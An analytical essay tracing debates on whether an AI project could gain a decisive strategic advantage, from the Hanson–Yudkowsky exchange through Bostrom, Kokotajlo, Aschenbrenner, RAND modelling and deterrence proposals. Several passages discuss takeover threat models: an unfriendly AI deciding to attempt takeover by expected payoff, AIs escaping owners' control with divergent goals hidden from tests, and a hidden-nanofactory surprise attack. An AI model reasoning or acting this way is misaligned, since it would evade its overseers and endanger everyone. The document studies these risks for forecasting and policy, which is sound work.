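Yudkowsky thought that only the steep landscape allowed self-fulfilling prophecies, because only there does the outcome depend on whether people expect others to share. He thought nanotechnology "probably" belonged there and AI belonged among the cliffs, so he had largely accepted Hanson's warning about nanotechnology. A race between nanofactory owners could have an outright winner if they expected a war, but not if they trusted one another enough to trade.

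Hanson wanted a reason to believe in the cliffs. He replied that people can make any technology look winner-take-all by expecting others to treat it that way, so anyone who says AI is far more winner-take-all than earlier technologies needs a very good additional argument. He allowed that the landscapes might lead to one, but he hadn't seen it yet.

Yudkowsky had also asked what an AI indifferent to people would do if it alone had nanotechnology. He gave illustrative payoffs of 10 for sharing and trading and 1,000 for taking over the universe. If a failed takeover pays nothing, the AI should attempt one when its chance of success is above 1%. Hanson agreed that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight, but complained that Yudkowsky hadn't defined "unfriendly". The example assumes the AI already has its advantage, and Hanson's doubts were mostly about how it would get one.

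### Would a singleton be so bad?

The next day, in *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local group the option of becoming a singleton. A group with that option might decline it, or it might take power and leave everyone free to run their own lives. Groups might also foresee the danger and sign agreements, which they could enforce by monitoring one another or inspecting the source code of one another's AIs.

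Yudkowsky was puzzled that Hanson seemed to find singletons so repellent, because he himself was repelled by a future without one. He thought that if many independent powers can attack one another, they will spend vast resources on defence. If nobody enforces property rights in space, they will race to grab whatever they can reach, and most of their descendants will do little except grab more. Yudkowsky took this picture from Hanson's own work, which describes such a race as burning the cosmic commons. He also feared that an owner of enough computing power could torture huge numbers of simulated minds where nobody could stop it. He argued that any world that reliably prevents slavery has some way to limit what people do with their own computers.

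Such limits could come from a single ruler or from some other arrangement. Yudkowsky wanted "certain stable global properties" and did not insist on a singleton to provide them. If no AI could improve fast enough to take over, he would favour a constitutional system that uploads set up and controlled by majority vote.

Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind to have, but he worried about the war it might take to create one. He said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight for himself or for those who shared his values. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was giving up too quickly. He argued that someone who came to believe in large, sudden jumps in capability should ask how to avoid a total war in those circumstances.

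Hanson replied that telling the world you are building an AI that will take over sounds like a declaration of total war. Yudkowsky objected that he cooperated with the world every time he went to a supermarket, and that his project had yet to stab anyone in the throat. Yudkowsky had a point by the definition in Hanson's post, since he was neither refusing to cooperate nor putting every resource into a fight. But Hanson's practical concern doesn't depend on the word "war". He compared the announcement to a person showing that he means to squash an ant after badly underestimating how it could retaliate. If new AIs can't easily take over the world, a project that says its AI will do so may provoke a serious conflict and gain nothing.

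The economist James Miller suggested in a comment that Hanson might be describing the years after the first uploads, when perhaps no group would dominate, and Yudkowsky the days around an intelligence explosion. Both could be right if the two events were far apart in time.

### Growth faster than anyone can react

By then Hanson had also given the shortest statement of his disagreement, in *Stuck In Throat*. He agreed that if an AI really could take over in the way Yudkowsky described, and nobody could prevent others from trying, the only reasonable strategy would be to build a friendly one first. He even said that he might join Yudkowsky's coalition on those assumptions. But he couldn't accept that an AI would improve so quickly, because doubling its abilities in an hour would be far faster than past trends suggested, or than most AI researchers he had spoken to expected.

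A project's growth rate matters because it determines how much time others have to respond. A project with a millionth of the world's capacity needs about twenty doublings to equal it. At one doubling an hour, it catches up in less than a day, before a rival six months behind can finish its own AI and before most governments can agree on a response. At one doubling a month, it needs twenty months, which gives the rival more than a year to use its own AI. At one doubling a year, it needs two decades. The same technology and lead can therefore make a project dominant or only rich, depending on how fast it doubles. Hanson said the key point was Yudkowsky's expectation that growth would be so fast compared with these lead and reaction times, and that he was waiting for an argument for it.

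Hanson had smaller doubts too. He wasn't sure that a single measure of "smarts" could capture most of what different AIs can do. He thought an AI's makers might slow its growth near the human level to find out its goals, and that fast uploads might be able to keep track of it.

Hanson's view changed little afterwards. In an interview with AI Impacts, a research group, he said that far too large a share of the people who think seriously about the future were focused on AI risk. He restated his position in *AI Risk, Again* (2023), after the arrival of ChatGPT. He expected a transition at some time in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI, that would last about a decade and leave the world economy doubling every few months or faster instead of every fifteen years. In support, he estimated that a fully automated factory using present technology could double itself in a few months.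 He accepted that machines could multiply quickly, but doubted that one owner's machines would do so while everybody else's stood still.

Hanson argued that if each AI venture is only a small part of the economy, some may escape their owners' control, much as some governments fall to coups, but people as a whole will still do well. He called foom logically possible, but thought it required many things to happen together. One venture would have to make an extremely powerful innovation and keep it from everyone else while the venture grew. The resulting system would have to manage enormous internal coordination problems and pursue its own goals, and those goals would have to diverge radically from its owners' without their tests revealing it in time. Hanson wrote that humans, farming and industry may each have begun with a single innovation, but that in each case large parts of the existing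 world grew together. That is debatable for humans, since chimpanzees did not share in the growth, a comparison Yudkowsky relied on in 2013.

Hanson also argued that the chatbots of 2023 were very unlike the self-improving agents that people feared. By 2026 that contrast had weakened, because leading AI models worked as agents and did a growing share of AI research. But several companies have such models, so this doesn't show that one project can outgrow the world.

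In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson put the probability of the whole scenario at much less than 1%. He wrote that few technologies advance in large jumps, few improve abilities broadly, and few are kept secret for long by one project. If each of these had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all three would occur together once in a thousand cases. But they may not be independent, since a project that makes a large and broadly useful jump has an unusually good reason to keep it secret. In September 2026, Hanson published a post called *Don't Other AIs*, whose title echoes his older complaint that the people who fear AIs most are often those who see them as alien rivals.

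## Decisive strategic advantage: when does a lead become dominance?

Hanson had asked how fast a project could grow compared with the time its rivals need to respond. Six years later, Nick Bostrom built a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) around much the same comparison. Bostrom wrote that a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". If the project uses that advantage to become the only decision-maker at the top, the result is a singleton.

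Very capable AI does not necessarily give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, that one type of AI could outperform the rest of humanity while rival owners each ran their own copies of it.

Bostrom compared the frontrunner's lead with the length of the takeoff, the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the historical technology races he examined, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. As in Hanson's comparison, a six-month lead could be decisive if the takeoff lasts a week but would hardly matter if it lasts thirty years. If the takeoff length is somewhere in between, the lead may or may not be decisive.

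Bostrom added that a rival may start before the leader finishes and still lose badly. Suppose the leader's first doubling of ability takes six months, the next three months, and each later one half as long as the one before. The leader completes ten doublings in just under a year. A rival following the same path one month behind has by then completed fewer than four, so the leader is more than eighty times as capable. If the ten doublings had been evenly spread over the same period, the leader would be less than twice as capable. How much a one-month lead matters therefore depends on whether growth accelerates.

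The AI researcher Paul Christiano dissented in a contribution to Grace's post, arguing that new technologies usually spread because a small group with better tools still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A commenter objected that a project needs only to beat the world's armies, or to steal what it can't make. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold jump would still leave the project smaller than those armies, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world. AI companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year, so by his reasoning a jump of a few hundred-fold might be enough.

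### Can a short lead be large enough?

Christiano expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this forecast in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* and argued that one project would still have at least a 30% chance of being able to take over.

Kokotajlo based his argument on history. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of thirty years earlier. A single warship of a new type could sometimes have sunk every older ship. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of it would take between four months and three years, and leads of that length are common in technology.

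Suppose the leader's research runs 100 times faster than usual. In three months the leader makes 25 years of ordinary progress, while a rival working at the usual speed makes three months' worth. If the rival then speeds up 100-fold too, the gap stops growing but doesn't close. The rival is still almost 25 years behind in ordinary progress, though only three months behind by the calendar.

The leader wouldn't have to produce more discoveries than everyone else combined, because it could use everything others published as well as its own secrets, while the others had only what was public. Kokotajlo doubted that spying and leaks would speed up 100-fold along with the research, because people would still work in ordinary companies and governments. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but he thought a whole economy leaked far more than one project would.

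Christiano objected that firms also use one another's private innovations by buying the products. A project that refuses to trade loses access to those innovations, much as Hanson's secretive nanofactory owner would fall behind those who trade.

Kokotajlo later realised he had made a more basic mistake by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the push comes from a wind behind both cars, however, the gap in seconds shrinks. Similarly, if a project has three years' worth of secret discoveries when public research becomes ten times faster, its rivals can make those discoveries in about four months. The project would need ten times as many secrets to remain three years ahead.

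In the example, if nine-tenths of the leader's progress comes from public research that its rivals can also use, three months at 100 times the usual speed puts the leader 2.5 years ahead instead of 25. Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion about Engelbart's group.

Kokotajlo conceded that the correction supported nearly the opposite conclusion when many groups share in the takeoff. He still thought dominance was more likely than in earlier technological revolutions, and guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to achieve it. He also thought a company might gain control of its own government instead of fighting it. The 30% figure is an intuition, but an observer would want to measure the share of progress that happens inside one project.

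Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a more recent war as an example in *Situational Awareness* (2024), the Gulf War of 1991. He wrote that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and stealth. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and a lead of months might be enough if AI improved very rapidly.

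The Gulf War comparison leaves out the work of turning designs into a fighting force. The coalition had already built its weapons, trained people to use them and bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war. A project with 25 years' worth of new designs would not yet have done any of this. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to overcome a nuclear deterrent too, with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. The Gulf War is not evidence for these guesses about future weapons.

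A nanofactory would be most useful in this interval between having a design and having the weapons, but neither Kokotajlo's essay nor Aschenbrenner's chapter on the race mentions nanotechnology. Bostrom does, in the chapter after the one on decisive advantage. In his scenario, nanofactories hidden around the world make the weapons for an AI's surprise attack.

### Do leads leak away?

Yudkowsky expected in 2008 that AIs with different designs would find it hard to use what other AIs had learned. This has turned out to be largely wrong for today's language models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Developers can also train a new model on an existing model's outputs, which is called distillation. This can pass on some abilities even if the two models have different designs and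 the existing model's weights are secret.

Several groups have measured how long the best open models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its own index of general ability. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the gap falling from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. If overall AI progress sped up over that period, some narrowing would follow from Kokotajlo's corrected argument, though better funding for open developers could also explain it.

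How far open models trail the frontier depends on the test. In cybersecurity, the British government's AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

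All of these figures compare models available outside the companies. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap may be wider. But a company trying to dominate would also have to outrun the other leading companies, which are much closer behind than the open developers. Leading companies also make new advances as others catch up with their old ones. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up". Competition has therefore stayed fierce despite a gap of a few months at the present speed of research. If research were 100 times faster, the same few months would equal decades of research at today's speed.

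Aschenbrenner thought that someone could explain the important algorithms in an hour's call, and that China would probably steal them unless American companies greatly improved their security. His case for a decisive American lead therefore assumes that the companies will change how they work.

A leader may keep its advantage in wealth and machinery even if its knowledge leaks. Tobias Sytsma (2026), an economist at the American research organisation RAND, examined this possibility in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. He defined such an advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. His model tracks the gaps between two blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have.

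In its simplest form, each gap tends to fade as the follower catches up, but each also feeds the other. Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. Let *a* and *b* be the rates at which the quality gap and the usage gap fade. Let β be how strongly usage improves quality, and ρ how strongly quality increases usage. With enough hardware, the lead grows when

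βρ > *ab*.

If both gaps fade at 20% a year, *ab* is 0.04. With β and ρ at 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead disappears, but with both at 0.3 it is 0.09 and the lead grows. The ratio βρ/*ab* works much like the cascade factor, with the lead growing when the ratio is above 1. If better AI speeds up AI research enough for the quality gap to widen by itself, the lead grows whatever the other numbers are. When hardware is scarce, income can create a similar loop, as the leader spends its extra earnings on data centres that the follower can't afford.

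Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. In about a fifth of the runs, the two converged. In the rest, the lead was growing by the model's definition, but the leader was on average only 30% richer after twenty years, which few people would call dominance.

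The "half" figure mostly reflects the model's assumptions. Sytsma drew the rate at which the quality gap feeds itself uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so AI progress should have been self-reinforcing from the outset in about five-eighths of the runs. Those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. Only about one in eighteen of the other runs reached a 100-fold gap, nearly always through hardware. Lead time also matters in this model, but much less than whether AI progress feeds itself. Lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap from about 42% to 60%.

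The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labour and that the strength of each feedback never changes. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma cautioned that the model measures income, not military power, and leaves out allies and other countries. A country with a hundredth of its rival's income might still have nuclear missiles.

### Can rivals stop the leader?

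The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Soviet spies had worked inside the American project, but catching up took four years because the Soviet Union also had to build the industry to make a bomb. This lead was longer than any measured gap between AI developers, and the United States didn't use it to take over the world.

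Readers of Grace's post disagreed about whether the United States could have used its early nuclear weapons to dominate the world. One suggested that it might have bombed Soviet cities with the few weapons it had and made more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany, had good air defences, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The United States never tried, so we can't settle the question from history. Much of the difficulty was slow production, which a self-copying factory would speed up. Grace added that even if the United States had come to dominate the world, a small group within the bomb project would have found it hard to do so.

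The United States proposed giving up its nuclear monopoly under the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under the control of an international body connected to the United Nations. The Soviet Union refused because it and its allies would have been outvoted there. A leader's offer of restraint may therefore fail if its rivals don't trust the institution that would enforce it.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that AI rivals wouldn't wait four years. They thought any state close to a monopoly on superintelligence would endanger the others' survival, whether it controlled the AI or lost control of it. The others would therefore threaten to sabotage its project, for example by secretly spoiling training runs or attacking data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.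 Peter Wildeford disagreed in a critique titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

A serious problem with deterrence is that it only works against AI development that states can detect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a large training run might be easy to sabotage, but rivals might get no warning if a little extra training of an existing model were enough. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep AI away from terrorists, yet weak enough for foreign states to watch and sabotage the work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. It also predicts that deterrence would slow AI development, not stop it.

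A reply in the magazine AI Frontiers, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, says that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and need little new reason to include AI. That makes some sabotage likely, but it doesn't show whether sabotage would work repeatedly against a well-defended project. Deterring a rival from building a nanofactory could be even harder, since a fridge-sized device is much easier to hide than a data centre.

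Sytsma's simulations also suggest that the follower's chances depend on whether the lead comes from self-reinforcing AI progress. He took the runs that had ended in a 100-fold gap and let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. A strong attempt to restrict the leader's research and hardware prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of those with it. Earlier action worked better, but governments would have less evidence that anything unusual was happening while the gap was still small.

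In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2024) argued that the prospect of a decisive lead is a reason not to race. Like people who favour a race, they assumed that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that other states know this. Those states then have good reason to attack the project before it finishes. If their spies can steal the results, the leader gains no lasting advantage, and if they can't, an attack becomes more tempting. An AI that could defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous to lose control of, and would give whoever controlled it enormous power at home.

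They thought a lead that grew gradually would rarely become dominance, because rivals would notice it in time to interfere and the improvements would spread across borders. So the advantage that justifies a race probably requires a sudden jump in an AI's ability, which is also when people would find it hardest to control.

Katzke and Futerman concluded that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. Suppose each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The paper's payoff table has these last two numbers swapped, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the other side did. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine, so even imperfect inspections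 might give each state enough confidence in its rival to hold back.

But the result depends on the payoffs. If a state values racing alone at 12, it should race whatever its rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner's view is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. He thought a few months' lead would be so valuable that any early treaty would tempt somebody to break it, and he wanted democracies to get about two years ahead and then offer China a deal. He also admitted that the incentive to strike first would be "tremendous", which is Katzke and Futerman's main point. Their argument relied on data centres being too large to hide, and they conceded that control would be harder if smaller or scattered ones were enough. They don't discuss nanotechnology, which might not need large sites.

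Other researchers want to make coming second less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) borrow the Cold War idea that a country which can survive an attack has less reason to strike first. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Another RAND paper argues that a country which loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it copes better with the accidents and disruption that follow. This assumes that the loser has time to recover. A country can ride out a rival's lead of several years, but resilience would do little in the fastest cases Yudkowsky described, where the leader wins before anyone else notices that it has begun.
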